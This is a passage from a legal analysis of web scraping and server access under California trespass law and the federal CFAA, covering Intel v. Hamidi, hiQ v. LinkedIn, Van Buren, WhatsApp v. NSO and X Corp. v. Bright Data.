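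This rule matters a great deal to website owners, because much of what they spend on unwanted automated traffic goes to filters and the engineers who update them. Spending on extra capacity is a harder case. Justice Brown, also dissenting, noted that Intel paid for enough capacity to keep its system from slowing down, and that it could have recovered damages if it had saved the money and let the system crash. Mosk thought this would encourage companies to buy too little capacity, which seems unlikely because an outage would usually cost a company far more than it could win in court. Still, it is somewhat unfair that an owner who absorbs a burden has no claim. The majority may have left room for such an owner by noting that Intel had no evidence that the emails added "any marginal cost" to running its computers. An owner who could trace a larger bandwidth bill to one visitor would have such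 evidence.

### CompuServe and eBay reinterpreted

Intel relied on federal decisions about bulk email and crawlers, but Werdegar read them as cases in which the defendant had impaired a computer's functioning or threatened to. Bulk mail had used up CompuServe's disk space and processing power. America Online sued two advertisers, alleging that one had sent more than 60 million messages in ten months and the other more than 92 million in seven. Even by Brown's highest estimate, Hamidi sent 210,000 in 21 months.

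Graham had also counted CompuServe's loss of goodwill as harm, under the part of § 218 that covers injury to something else in which the possessor has a legal interest. Werdegar noted in a footnote that the Restatement's own explanation limits this part to bodily injury and damage to other chattels or land, which excludes goodwill. She did not need to decide whether CompuServe's loss could ever count, because CompuServe's customers had complained about how the email service worked, whereas Intel was complaining about what Hamidi had written.

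*eBay* was harder to distinguish. Intel quoted Whyte's statement that the law recognises no right to use another person's property, even a small part of a server's capacity. Werdegar wrote that, taken alone, this was not a correct statement of California law. Whyte had also predicted that other aggregators would copy Bidder's Edge and overload eBay's servers, so Werdegar treated *eBay* as a case of threatened impairment. She also rejected *Oyster*'s broader reading of *eBay*.

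After *Hamidi*, the risk that others will imitate the defendant is the only part of Whyte's finding of harm that a California plaintiff can safely use. Brown argued that if impairment through widespread imitation is enough, Intel should win, because many people behaving like Hamidi would probably impair its system. The majority answered that Intel had not shown that anyone was likely to imitate him. That was enough to decide Intel's case, but it left open whether a court should hold one visitor responsible for what others might do.

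### Should the law treat a server like land?

Richard Epstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, urged the court on behalf of several industry groups to change the rule. He proposed extending the law of trespass to land to cover "all interactive Web sites and servers", so that an owner could sue over any unauthorised contact, however harmless. He argued that although a server can be moved, it has to stay at a known internet address to be useful, so it is effectively fixed like a plot of land.

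Epstein also argued that most companies would go on allowing email, searches and links because they benefit from them. When an owner refused someone access, the two could negotiate a licence at a price that reflected what access was worth to each of them. He expected these bargains to produce "the right social result".

Werdegar rejected the comparison with land because a telephone must also keep a known number, yet nobody treats it as land. She then showed that Intel would lose even under land law, because in California an intangible intrusion, such as an electromagnetic transmission, is a trespass to land only if it causes physical damage. Epstein was therefore asking for more protection against such intrusions than landowners have.

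Justice Werdegar set out the economic arguments of Richard Epstein's critics. Mark Lemley, then at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that under a property rule each of the internet's hundreds of millions of users would need advance permission from everyone they wanted to contact and from the owner of every server in between. Dan Hunter of the University of Pennsylvania asked whether people would have to read the terms of every email system they wrote to. Lawrence Lessig of Stanford argued that eBay itself benefited greatly from an open network, and that using the network would cost more if machines had to negotiate before entering each site.

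The majority left the state's legislature to decide whether to create an absolute right to exclude. It accepted that such a right might make spammers bear the costs they impose, but thought it would be rash to adopt one while the likely effects on communication were in dispute.

Epstein's prediction depends on bargaining being easy. eBay and Bidder's Edge, which both had a lot at stake, negotiated for months and failed, and a search engine would have to bargain with millions of sites. Lemley's objection, though, applies to a stricter rule than Intel needed. Hamidi had received a written demand to stop, and a court could enforce such demands without requiring anyone to ask permission first. The narrower question is whether courts should enforce an owner's express refusal when the visitor does no harm, and the dissenters argued that they should.

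### The dissents

Brown began with a political candidate who spray-paints a slogan on the bumpers of a rival's campaign cars in paint that washes off. The cars drive as well as before, but she thought it obvious that the rival should get an injunction. She made four main arguments for treating Intel's computers in the same way:

- Limiting an owner's damages to actual loss prevents a windfall. An injunction brings no windfall, so the same limit should not apply when the owner wants only to stop the conduct.
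- Intel had suffered a loss. If it received 200,000 emails and each took six seconds to skim and delete, that came to about 333 hours of work. The Restatement's toothbrush example shows that a thing can lose value to its owner without any physical change.
- Taking the benefit of property that someone else has paid for is wrong in itself. A federal court in New York had allowed a company to pursue a claim against barge operators who used its mooring buoys without permission, and Brown read the case as requiring no damage to the buoys.
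- The US Supreme Court had let householders order a company to stop sending them mail, for whatever reason. Speakers may make a first approach, but they must stop when the owner objects.

She added that a right to exclude also protects communication, because employers who can't keep anyone out may stop letting their staff use email freely.

Mosk, whom Chief Justice Ronald George joined, focused on the difference between the public internet and a company's internal network. He compared Hamidi to someone who walks into a private office's mailroom, takes over the cart and drops leaflets on 30,000 desks. He pointed out that self-help, which the Restatement offers in place of a claim for harmless meddling, had failed here. In his view, part of a private network's value is the ability to keep intruders out, so Hamidi had made Intel's network less valuable. He also thought the majority's rule would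 leave senders unable to know when their messages would overload the system and make them liable.

The majority replied that Hamidi had used only the part of the system that Intel had opened to outsiders, and that a company that connects its email to the internet must expect some unwelcome messages. It added that an injunction is an act of the state, so constitutional free speech protections apply. If anyone had a right not to listen, it was the individual employees, who could ask Hamidi to take them off his list. Justice Joyce Kennard, concurring, asked whether calling a mobile phone is a trespass when the phone's owner objects but the person who uses it does not.

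Brown's distinction between damages and injunctions is the strongest point in the dissents. The worry that owners will sue over trifles to collect nominal damages does not apply to a company that seeks only an injunction. But an injunction enforces a right, so the dissenters still had to show that harmless contact violates one. Mosk's argument about value does not show this, because if losing control over who makes contact reduces a network's value, every unwanted message is harmful and the requirement of harm has no effect.

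### Other states and other countries

*Hamidi* binds only courts applying California law, although the majority believed it was stating the general American rule. The 1991 North Carolina decision that Brown cited had reached the opposite conclusion, and the year after *Hamidi* an appeals court upheld the *Register.com* injunction in New York, which rested on mere interference with possession. A company with servers or users in several states therefore has reason to consider carefully where to sue.

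Outside the United States, a claimant may not need to prove harm. Brown cited a third English textbook, *Clerk & Lindsell on Torts* (1995), for the view that deliberate meddling with goods is actionable even if harmless. She also traced the rule that chasing someone's animals is a trespass back to a case from 1610. These authorities concern people who handle goods or chase animals, so an English claimant would still have to persuade a judge that an electronic request counts as touching a server.

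In *Electronic Trespass in Canada* (2006), a prize-winning student paper, James Macdonald argued that Canadian courts should recognise claims over electronic contact without requiring claimants to show actual damage. The Supreme Court of British Columbia had a chance to rule on this in *Century 21 Canada v. Rogers Communications* (2011). Zoocasa, a property search site owned by a subsidiary of the telecoms company Rogers, had repeatedly copied listings and photographs from the estate agency Century 21's website, although that website's terms forbade it.

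Justice Robert Punnett dismissed the trespass claim because Century 21's website ran on another company's servers. Barry Sookman's *Website terms copyright used to shut down real estate data scraping* (2011) explains that Century 21 had no possessory interest in the machines, so it could not sue for trespass. The law firm Blakes noted in *Court Enforces Terms Of Use Against Website Scraper* (2011) that the judge left open whether electronic signals are physical enough for the tort. Because he dismissed the claim for lack of possession, he did not need to decide whether a claimant must prove harm, and the case did not test Macdonald's view. If other courts follow Punnett on possession, most small websites will be unable to sue in trespass however heavy the load, because they also rent their servers.

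Century 21 nevertheless got a permanent injunction, because Zoocasa had broken a contract. The site's terms said that anyone who went beyond the home page agreed to them, and Punnett held that they bound a visitor who had adequate notice. Century 21 proved no loss from the breach, and he awarded it $1,000. It thus obtained in contract, without proving harm, the kind of order that Intel had failed to get in trespass.

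### WhatsApp v. NSO Group

A spyware case showed the limits of the California rule. WhatsApp, the messaging service, alleged that the Israeli company NSO Group had used WhatsApp's servers to send malicious code to about 1,400 phones and other devices in April and May 2019. NSO had opened WhatsApp accounts and disguised the code as ordinary calls. In *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the trespass claim.

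WhatsApp argued that its system was valuable because it carried messages securely, and that NSO had reduced its value by misusing it. Judge Phyllis Hamilton answered that this confused WhatsApp's servers with its service. WhatsApp did not claim that the 1,400 messages had slowed its system, which had 1.5 billion users, and the attack depended on the servers working exactly as intended. Under *Hamidi*, the money WhatsApp had spent responding to the attack did not count as harm to the servers. Its alleged loss of goodwill did not count either, because WhatsApp had not linked it to any impairment of the servers. Hamilton allowed WhatsApp to amend the claim but doubted that it could be fixed. WhatsApp never filed an amended version, according to her later order in *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2024).

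A system owner may therefore have no trespass claim against an intruder who uses the system to attack the owner's customers, as long as the system keeps running smoothly. This outcome is easier to defend because the spyware ended up on phones belonging to WhatsApp's users, who would have had a better case that NSO had impaired their property.

WhatsApp's claim under the CFAA survived. Liability under the anti-hacking statute depends on whether the defendant had permission to use the part of the computer it reached, and WhatsApp alleged that NSO had bypassed technical restrictions to reach call settings that users could not access. The statute also defines loss to include "the cost of responding to an offense", so WhatsApp could rely on its response costs, which had not helped its trespass claim. In December 2024 Hamilton held NSO liable for hacking and breach of contract, as the privacy group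 EPIC reported in *NSO Group Liable Under CFAA for Hacking WhatsApp Servers* (2024).

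## hiQ v. LinkedIn: anti-hacking law and open websites

WhatsApp could win under the CFAA after losing in trespass because the statute does not require an impaired machine. The owner must show an unauthorised entry and money lost or spent because of it. After *Hamidi*, this made the CFAA more attractive than trespass for a California company whose servers could easily absorb the unwanted traffic.

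Congress passed the first version of the law in 1984. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023) repeats a popular account that traces the law to the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into the computer that controls American nuclear weapons. After seeing the film, President Reagan reportedly asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether this could happen. The 1984 law covered little more than government computers and financial records. In 1996 Congress extended it to information on any "protected computer", which now means practically any computer connected to the internet.

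### What the owner must prove

Website owners rely mainly on subsection (a)(2) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18 § 1030*, the section that contains the CFAA. An owner who sues under it must usually prove that:

- the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer "without authorization", or had some access and exceeded it;
- the defendant obtained information by doing so;
- the owner lost at least $5,000 within a year as a result.

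This fits a claim against a scraper better than one against a sender of email like Hamidi, whose messages took no information from Intel's computers. Loss includes the cost of assessing the damage and the response costs WhatsApp relied on, so the hard question under the statute is usually what "without authorization" means.

### Facebook v. Power Ventures

Power Ventures ran Power.com, a site that let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. In December 2008 it offered $100 to the first 100 people who brought 100 new friends to the site. When a user clicked "Yes, I do!", Power posted the promotion through that person's Facebook account, and Facebook's system often sent invitations to the user's friends. More than 60,000 promotional emails went out.

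Facebook learned of the campaign on December 1 and sent Power a cease-and-desist letter the same day. It also tried to get Power to accept its terms for outside developers, but Power resisted. When Facebook blocked Power's IP address, Power switched to others. Facebook sued on December 20, and the campaign ended about a month later.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided the case in *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), usually called *Power Ventures*. Judge Susan Graber held that Power had not broken the CFAA at first, because it could reasonably have thought that its users' consent was enough. After Facebook's letter, it could no longer reasonably think so. She compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and then walks into the bank with a shotgun. If the bank throws the borrower out, the friend's permission isn't enough to let them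 back in. Power likewise needed permission both from the users, who controlled their own data, and from Facebook, which stored it on its servers.

The shotgun makes the comparison more persuasive than it should be, because anyone can see why a bank would eject an armed visitor. Facebook did not have to show that Power was dangerous. It only had to refuse access and prove a loss, and nobody disputed that its staff had spent more than $5,000 worth of time dealing with Power. Three days after the letter, a Power executive conceded in an email that the company may have interfered with Facebook's "possessory interest in the computer system", but argued that it had done no damage. The lack of damage would have been a good defence in a California trespass case. For sites with a login, the result came close to the rule Richard Epstein had proposed in *Hamidi*, under which an owner could sue over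 harmless contact.

Graber wrote that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough for liability under the CFAA. Getting around an IP block is not enough either, because a blocked visitor may not know about the block, or may think a flatmate on the same connection caused it. Power was liable because it had received an individual letter and then deliberately ignored it.

The trial judge had awarded Facebook about $3 million, but the appeal judges dismissed an anti-spam claim and limited damages to the period after the letter. According to an update to *CFAA Double Feature* (2016), a post on the case by the law firm Proskauer, Facebook ended up with almost $80,000, including what it spent on blocking Power and negotiating with it. It also got a permanent injunction, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed both in 2019. Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent again raised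 the question of whether a user's permission is enough.

### The injunction against LinkedIn

Facebook required a username and password, but LinkedIn, the professional networking site, let its members make their profiles visible to anyone with a browser. hiQ Labs, founded in 2012, used bots to collect names, job titles, work histories and skills from those public profiles, and sold analyses of the data to employers. One product, Keeper, tried to identify the employees whom other companies were most likely to recruit. Another, Skill Mapper, summarised the skills of a client's workforce.

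LinkedIn's robots.txt file prohibited automated access, with exceptions such as Google's search crawler. Its software also slowed or blocked suspicious IP addresses and stopped about 95 million automated attempts to copy data a day. Yet LinkedIn had tolerated hiQ for some time. LinkedIn employees attended hiQ's conferences from October 2015, and one of them won an award there in 2016.

In May 2017 LinkedIn sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter threatening claims under the CFAA, California's computer-access law and the common law of trespass. LinkedIn also said that it had put technical blocks in place. hiQ was raising money at the time, and its chief executive reported that the financing stalled and several employees left. hiQ sued in June, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted a preliminary injunction requiring LinkedIn to withdraw the letter, remove any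 barriers to hiQ's access to public profiles and put up no new ones.

In the earlier server cases, owners asked judges to keep visitors out, but in hiQ a visitor obtained an order requiring the owner to let it in. The order also barred LinkedIn from using self-help against hiQ.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in September 2019 and, after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider, upheld it again in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022). Judge Marsha Berzon wrote that hiQ would probably go out of business without the data. Because that hardship greatly outweighed LinkedIn's, hiQ needed to raise only "serious questions" about the merits of the case. Much of what people quote from *hiQ* is therefore provisional.

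hiQ's main claim was that LinkedIn had interfered with its contracts with clients such as eBay and Capital One. LinkedIn answered that it was protecting its members and its investment. Berzon doubted this for several reasons. LinkedIn did not own the profiles, and it sold recruiters a product that alerted them when people changed theirs. It had also sent the letter within a month of its chief executive's announcing plans for a product rather like Skill Mapper.

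LinkedIn's privacy argument had some merit. More than 50 million members had at some time used a setting that stops LinkedIn from notifying their contacts of profile changes. Someone who updates a public profile before looking for a new job may not expect a company to report the change to their employer. Judge Berzon replied that many members may only have wanted to spare their contacts the notifications, and that an employer could look at a public profile anyway. An employer could, but is unlikely to check every employee's profile each week, whereas a bot can do so easily.

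LinkedIn also argued that the CFAA defeated all of hiQ's state-law claims, because any scraping after its cease-and-desist letter was "without authorization". The case therefore depended largely on whether a website owner can withdraw permission to view a page that is open to the public.

### Van Buren and the gates

In 2021 the Supreme Court decided Van Buren v. United States, a criminal case about the CFAA. It then set aside the Ninth Circuit's 2019 hiQ decision and told that court to reconsider in light of Van Buren. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his own valid login to look up a number plate in a police database after a man helping the FBI offered him around $5,000. His department allowed such searches only for police work, and a jury convicted him of exceeding his authorised access.

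In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed Van Buren's conviction by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as a forbidden folder. Having a bad reason to look at something they are allowed to see is not enough. She called the test "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter the system, or a certain area within it. The government's broader reading would have made it a crime to send a personal email from a work computer.

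In a footnote, Barrett declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies do too. It is therefore unclear whether a cease-and-desist letter closes the gate or only tells the recipient that the owner objects.

Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, relied on property law. He cited a Restatement example in which a landowner lets one neighbour draw water from a spring for the neighbour's own use but refuses another. If the first neighbour enters to fetch water for the second, that is a trespass. Barrett replied that Congress had passed the statute because older law had failed to deal with computer crime, so judges should not read old property rules into it. Her answer also weakens arguments like Graber's bank comparison.

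Barrett's comments on damage and loss could matter almost as much to website owners. She wrote that the statute's definitions of these terms focus on "technological harms", such as corrupted files. If judges apply this reading strictly, the staff time that met the CFAA's loss requirement in *Power Ventures* may no longer be enough, and owners would face a requirement closer to the one in *Hamidi*. The definition of loss still lists the cost of responding to an offence, which supports the older approach. Berzon noted that LinkedIn had not alleged any technological harm from hiQ's scraping.

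### No gate on a public page

In 2022 Berzon applied the image of gates to websites. When a computer requires permission to enter, the gate is up for people who have it and down for everyone else. A computer that serves public pages, she wrote, "has erected no gates to lift or lower in the first place". If access is open by default, refusing one visitor is a ban, and ignoring the ban does not make the visitor's access "without authorization". She found support in the congressional debates, where members compared the offence to breaking and entering. A public website may still have private areas, and entering those without permission would break the law.

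Judge Berzon distinguished *Power Ventures* because Facebook's data sat behind a password. That is the only difference that matters much, since hiQ and Power Ventures both received cease-and-desist letters, knew they were unwelcome and faced technical blocks. A site with a weak password therefore has more protection under the CFAA than an open site that spends heavily on detecting bots. This is because a password applies to everyone, so anyone who encounters one knows that the pages behind it are private. However, an owner who wants the statute's protection has to shut out casual readers as well as scrapers.

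A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Once Again, LinkedIn Can’t Use CFAA To Stop Unwanted Scraping* (2022), inferred from the opinion that robots.txt files and cease-and-desist letters no longer matter under the CFAA for public pages, because neither creates a technical barrier. The effect of IP blocks was less clear, because LinkedIn had used them and Berzon did not explain why a block that stops a visitor is not a gate. She would presumably say that a gate has to apply to visitors generally. But modern bot filters can challenge every visitor, and the opinion gives little guidance on those.

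### Trespass and information monopolies

Berzon added that victims of scraping had other options and that trespass claims "may still be available". In a footnote, she suggested that scraping beyond the owner's consent might be a trespass "at least when it causes demonstrable harm". She did not decide the point because LinkedIn had not relied on trespass on appeal.

The cases in her footnote conflict. She contrasted *eBay*, *Register.com* and a 2004 decision by a federal court in Texas with *Ticketmaster* and *Hamidi*. The Texas court had allowed Southwest Airlines to pursue a company that scraped its fares, even if the scraping did no physical harm. She described *eBay* as a case in which the crawler had exceeded the owner's consent, even without physical harm. The Supreme Court of California had read it more narrowly, as a case of threatened impairment, and its reading prevails on California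 law. The footnote therefore gives an owner in California little beyond what *Hamidi* already allows.

LinkedIn argued that the injunction would invite attacks and push companies to put public pages behind passwords. Berzon thought it more dangerous to let such companies decide, "on any basis", who could collect the data, because that could create "information monopolies". She pointed out that the companies did not own the data, had made it public and were using it themselves. Under the injunction, LinkedIn could still defend itself against harmful intrusions.

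The warning applies best to platforms that hold what their users have posted. A newspaper that writes its own articles has a stronger claim to control them, and it has copyright. LinkedIn had a plausible objection, because hiQ had built its business on a database that LinkedIn had spent years attracting people to. But the judges had evidence that LinkedIn wanted to be the only company selling analyses of information its members had made public. Berzon's argument seems sound against that kind of selective refusal, but it gives much less support to a general right to crawl, especially if the owner turns away every bot.

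### How hiQ lost

By the time of the 2022 ruling, LinkedIn was telling the district court that hiQ was out of business. hiQ replied that it still existed and possible partners were interested in its technology. Because the CFAA was of little help on public pages, LinkedIn turned to its User Agreement, which hiQ had accepted and which banned bots and scraping. On October 27, 2022, the district court ruled that the agreement clearly and enforceably prohibited unauthorised scraping and the creation of fake accounts. It also decided to penalise hiQ for failing to preserve evidence.

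The companies then settled, and hiQ gave up the access that the Ninth Circuit had twice protected. Their *Stipulation and Proposed Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022) ordered hiQ to pay $500,000 and to delete its LinkedIn profile data and the software it had written to collect and analyse that data. It also bars hiQ and people acting with it from using automated tools on LinkedIn without written permission, "whether logged in to a LinkedIn account or not". Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022) reports that the court entered the judgment on December 8 and notes that the judgment's bans do not expressly distinguish public from password-protected pages.

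hiQ made its broadest concession on trespass. It agreed that LinkedIn had "established judgment as to liability" for trespass to chattels and for misappropriation, another common law tort. On the CFAA it agreed only that LinkedIn "may establish" liability, based on its data collection and on its use of fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. The fake accounts fit the Ninth Circuit's view of the statute, because those pages had a gate.

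hiQ's concession on trespass proves little. The parties recorded that LinkedIn had suffered irreparable injury, but described no slowdown, lost capacity or other harm to its servers. hiQ had already lost on contract, so it had good reason to concede even a weak claim to end the lawsuit. *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022), by the law firm ZwillGen, points out that hiQ's concessions on computer-access law are not precedent because they came from an agreement, and the same is true of its concession on trespass. *What Recent Rulings in 'hiQ v. LinkedIn' and Other Cases Say*, by Farella Braun + Martel, which had represented hiQ, argues that the settlement left the Ninth Circuit's reading of the CFAA intact. The firm is right that a private settlement cannot overrule an appeals court. No court reached a final judgment in a contested proceeding on whether hiQ had violated the CFAA or committed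 a trespass.

### What each claim protects

The table compares how the two claims would probably apply in California after *Hamidi* and *hiQ*.

| What the visitor does | Trespass to chattels | CFAA, subsection (a)(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies public pages without slowing the server | No claim | Probably no claim |
| Copies public pages and slows the server | Claim | Probably no claim |
| Uses a stolen password to read private files, without slowing the server | No claim | Claim, if the loss reaches $5,000 |
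| Keeps using password-protected pages after a written refusal, without slowing the server | No claim | Claim, if the loss reaches $5,000 |

The CFAA protects the privacy of data on a computer. Congress wanted to punish the theft of a confidential file even if copying it barely used the server. Trespass protects the computer's ability to work, including when it serves pages open to everyone. The CFAA also has a separate offence for deliberately damaging a computer by sending it code or commands, and damage includes making a system unavailable. That offence could cover someone who floods a public website on purpose. But a careless operator whose crawler slows a public site does not intend the damage, so the owner would need to sue in trespass, which requires only that the operator intended the contact.

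Criminal liability is the other large difference. Trespass to chattels leads only to a lawsuit, while a prosecutor can charge someone under subsection (a)(2) without proving any loss. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the person acted for commercial advantage or private gain. Courts must give the statute's words the same meaning in civil and criminal cases, so if LinkedIn had been right about its letter, hiQ's staff would have risked prison for reading pages that anyone else could open. A private company could then have made ordinary browsing a federal crime for a particular person by sending them a letter. Berzon relied on the rule that judges read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, which is the best argument for her result. That rule does not apply to a civil trespass claim, where a harmless visitor would face at most an order to stay away.

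## X Corp. v. Bright Data and Reddit v. Anthropic: proving harm from mass scraping

Judge Berzon suggested in *hiQ* that the owner of a public website might still sue a scraper in trespass if the scraping did demonstrable harm, but she did not say what evidence would prove it. The question came up the following year, when X Corp., which owns the social network formerly known as Twitter, sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraping software, access to proxy servers, and data it has scraped from websites.

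X Corp.'s first complaint, filed in July 2023, mostly concerned its terms of service. The company added a trespass claim that November. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed that claim in May 2024, then allowed a rewritten version to proceed in November 2024. The law had not changed between the two rulings, but X Corp. had new lawyers and had added facts about its servers.

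### The first complaint

A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would make a valid claim. Reciting the legal test does not count as alleging a fact. X Corp. had alleged that Bright Data would impair the "condition, quality, and value" of its servers, which is almost the wording of § 218 of the Restatement. Its only other allegation about the servers was that Bright Data had reduced the capacity available to legitimate users, with no amount, date or example. At the hearing, Alsup asked X Corp.'s lawyer whether he could even say that Bright Data was intruding, and the lawyer answered "we can't". The company had inferred the intrusion from the data Bright Data offered for sale.

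Alsup applied *Hamidi* and dismissed the trespass claim, since breaking a website's terms does not in itself slow a server. He also dismissed X Corp.'s contract claim over automated access for lack of harm. He accepted that there was a contract, because Bright Data had opened an account in 2016 and had known the terms since then, but in California a breach that causes no damage gives no right to sue. A Canadian owner may be better off on this point, because Century 21 won an injunction against Zoocasa.

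Alsup accepted that trespass could apply to some web requests, such as a denial-of-service attack that floods a server until it goes offline. X Corp. therefore had to show that ordinary commercial scraping had at least some of the same effect.

### Why uneven load mattered

X Corp.'s second attempt contained numbers, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out in its November order. They are X Corp.'s allegations, and they cover all scrapers together:

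- Scrapers made up 3 to 5 percent of X's total traffic.
- At some moments they made up 10 to 20 percent.
- At some locations on the site they made 99 percent of the requests.
- X Corp. bought 10 to 20 percent more server capacity than it would otherwise have needed, and spent over $100 million a year on capacity to relieve or avoid the strain.

A 3 to 5 percent increase in traffic would not have been enough to prove harm, because a large site can usually absorb it and, under *Hamidi*, using some of a server's capacity is not harm. X Corp. argued that the extra traffic was uneven. It assigns particular kinds of request to particular servers, so some can be overloaded while others sit idle. For example, people who visit Elon Musk's page mostly want to read his posts, while scrapers account for nearly all the requests for his profile information.

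Suppose, as a simplified example, that a site has 100 servers, each able to answer 1,000 requests a second, and ordinary visitors send 600 a second to each. Scrapers add 2,400 requests a second, a little under 4 percent of the new total. Spread evenly across all the servers, that is 24 more requests a second for each, and nobody notices. If they all go to the four servers that hold follower lists, each of them receives 1,200 requests a second and starts to fail, while the other 96 still have spare capacity.

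Scrapers also request content that people rarely view. Websites keep popular content in a cache, a fast store of recently used data, so that they don't have to fetch it again each time. A scraper working through millions of old posts and obscure profiles repeatedly requests data that isn't in the cache, so X has to fetch it from storage that takes more resources to reach.

X Corp. alleged that scraping caused malfunctions, with individual servers failing from time to time and human users having a "glitchy, lagged" experience. It explained which machines were failing and why, whereas eBay had offered only the scraper's share of total traffic and predictions of harm.

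Alsup also described each scraper as at least a million times as burdensome as a normal user, because X Corp. said that a scraper typically made millions more requests and that each request was at least as taxing. This addresses his remark in May that a scraper may need fewer files than a browser. However, the comparison is weaker because a scraping company collects data for many customers, and a million people who each load a page put a similar load on the server. Whether the requests overload anything matters more than how many each visitor makes.

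### Buying servers and keeping scrapers out

Under *Hamidi*, money an owner spends to keep a visitor out doesn't count as the required harm. X Corp. had listed the cost of its anti-scraping staff and software, and Bright Data objected that these expenses were not damage to property. Judge Alsup thought the objection irrelevant because X Corp. also alleged that scrapers had got through and harmed its servers.

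Bright Data then made the same argument about the new servers. It said they worked as intended, so X Corp. could not claim harm to them, whatever its reason for buying them. Alsup replied that the harm was to the servers X Corp. already had, which failed or would have failed under the scrapers' requests. The money X Corp. spent on additional servers measured how much use of the old ones it had lost.

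If strangers sit at two of a café's ten tables all day, the owner might buy two more. Nobody has damaged the new tables, but their price, unlike the price of a lock on the door, is a reasonable estimate of what the strangers have cost her.

Alsup's reasoning is strongest for servers that had already failed. It is weaker for servers that X Corp. only expected to fail, because *Hamidi* excludes the cost of avoiding the injury as well as the cost of preventing the tort, and buying extra capacity in advance avoids an injury. Alsup could partly avoid this problem because X Corp. alleged that some failures continued after it bought the capacity. Bright Data would have had a better argument if the new servers had stopped the failures completely.

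Still, his reading seems better because it largely removes the oddity Justice Brown complained of in *Hamidi*, that an owner who lets a system crash has a better claim than one who pays to keep it running.

At trial, X Corp. would have had to prove that it bought the capacity because of scrapers. A social network also buys capacity for sporting events, elections and growth, and Bright Data could have argued that X Corp.'s own design concentrated a modest load on a few machines. Alsup touched on the design argument in November and said that without scrapers X Corp. would plausibly have used much of its equipment differently.

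Bright Data also relied on the WhatsApp ruling, arguing that scrapers, like NSO's spyware, need the servers to work normally. Alsup accepted the comparison for how scrapers gain access, but said that what they do afterwards impairs the servers, which WhatsApp had not alleged of NSO's messages.

### Bright Data's share of the load

None of X Corp.'s figures measured Bright Data's own traffic. X Corp. called Bright Data an industry leader and a substantial source of scraping requests, and said that only Bright Data could now know the exact amount. Bright Data did not dispute that a valid claim against scrapers in general would also be valid against it, so Alsup assumed this.

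This left open the hardest question from *eBay*, whether an owner can hold one visitor responsible for the combined effect of many. X Corp. was in a better position than eBay because the other scrapers were already there, so it did not have to predict imitators. But a company that sends a hundredth of the scraping requests has good reason to contest a point that Bright Data conceded. Before trial, X Corp. could have demanded documents showing how many requests Bright Data and its customers had sent. A small site owner suing an operator that hides behind proxies may not know whom to ask for such documents.

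X Corp. also had to show that Bright Data entered without consent. In May, Alsup had seen nothing deceptive in changing IP addresses, since anyone who switches from a home connection to a phone does so. In November, he considered X Corp.'s new allegations that visitors had to log in to see most of its content and that it limited how much each visitor could view. X Corp. also alleged that Bright Data used fake accounts and millions of rotating addresses to get around the limits, and returned after being blocked. Alsup wrote that scrapers tricked X into giving them "not a second, not a third, but a millionth turn". He let X Corp. pursue a claim under California's unfair competition law on that basis, and he found it plausible that Bright Data knew it had no permission.

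He did not treat this as settled law. He observed that judges who found no damage from scrapers had not needed to consider consent, and that those who found damage had done so at a preliminary stage, with little evidence before them.

### Claims about access and claims about copying

X Corp. objected both to Bright Data's use of its computers and to its copying and selling of posts. Alsup treated these objections separately in both orders. The objection to computer use could succeed if X Corp. alleged harm. The objection to copying failed both times because of copyright preemption, which bars state-law claims that duplicate or obstruct federal copyright law.

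There are two main kinds of preemption. Express preemption, under section 301 of the Copyright Act of 1976, defeats a state-law claim that concerns the kind of material copyright covers and gives the plaintiff rights equivalent to a copyright owner's. Judges often ask whether the claim requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying. Trespass to a server does, because the owner has to show contact with a machine and, in California, harm to it. Conflict preemption defeats a state-law claim that would interfere with Congress's goals, even if the rights are not equivalent. Skadden (2024) noted that Alsup relied on conflict preemption and that his decision could matter to any company that uses its terms to prohibit scraping.

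X Corp. does not own the posts on its network. Users keep their copyright and give the company a non-exclusive licence, which lets it display the posts but not stop others from using them. Yet its terms forbade scraping and selling them. Alsup explained that the company did not take ownership because it would have risked losing legal protections that shield websites from liability for what their users post. In his view, X Corp. wanted to control the posts as a copyright owner could, while avoiding the burdens of ownership.

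He found that this conflicted with copyright law in three ways. A photographer who posts a picture on X has the right to let others copy it, but the terms would let X Corp. stop them. The public may make fair use of a copyrighted work, for example by quoting it in a review, but the terms would require X Corp.'s permission and often a payment. And nobody can own facts such as user names and like counts, but the terms would give X Corp. control over those too.

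In November X Corp. answered that it claimed no copyright in the scraped material, so there could be no conflict with copyright law. Judge Alsup thought this weakened X Corp.'s position, since a company with no right to exclude copying was trying to get one from state law. He imagined a historian who fills a manuscript with facts and other people's quotations, and a second historian who copies only the facts and quotations. The first might sue over unlawful access to the manuscript, but not over the copying, because copyright does not protect the effort of collecting facts.

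The two orders came out as follows.

| X Corp.'s claim | May 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Trespass to chattels | Dismissed, no facts showing harm | Allowed |
| Breach of contract, and inducing others to breach, by accessing the site | Dismissed, no damage | Allowed |
| Fraudulent business practices | Dismissed, no misrepresentation | Allowed |
| Breach of contract, and inducing others to breach, by copying posts | Preempted | Preempted |
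| Misappropriation and unjust enrichment | Preempted | Preempted |

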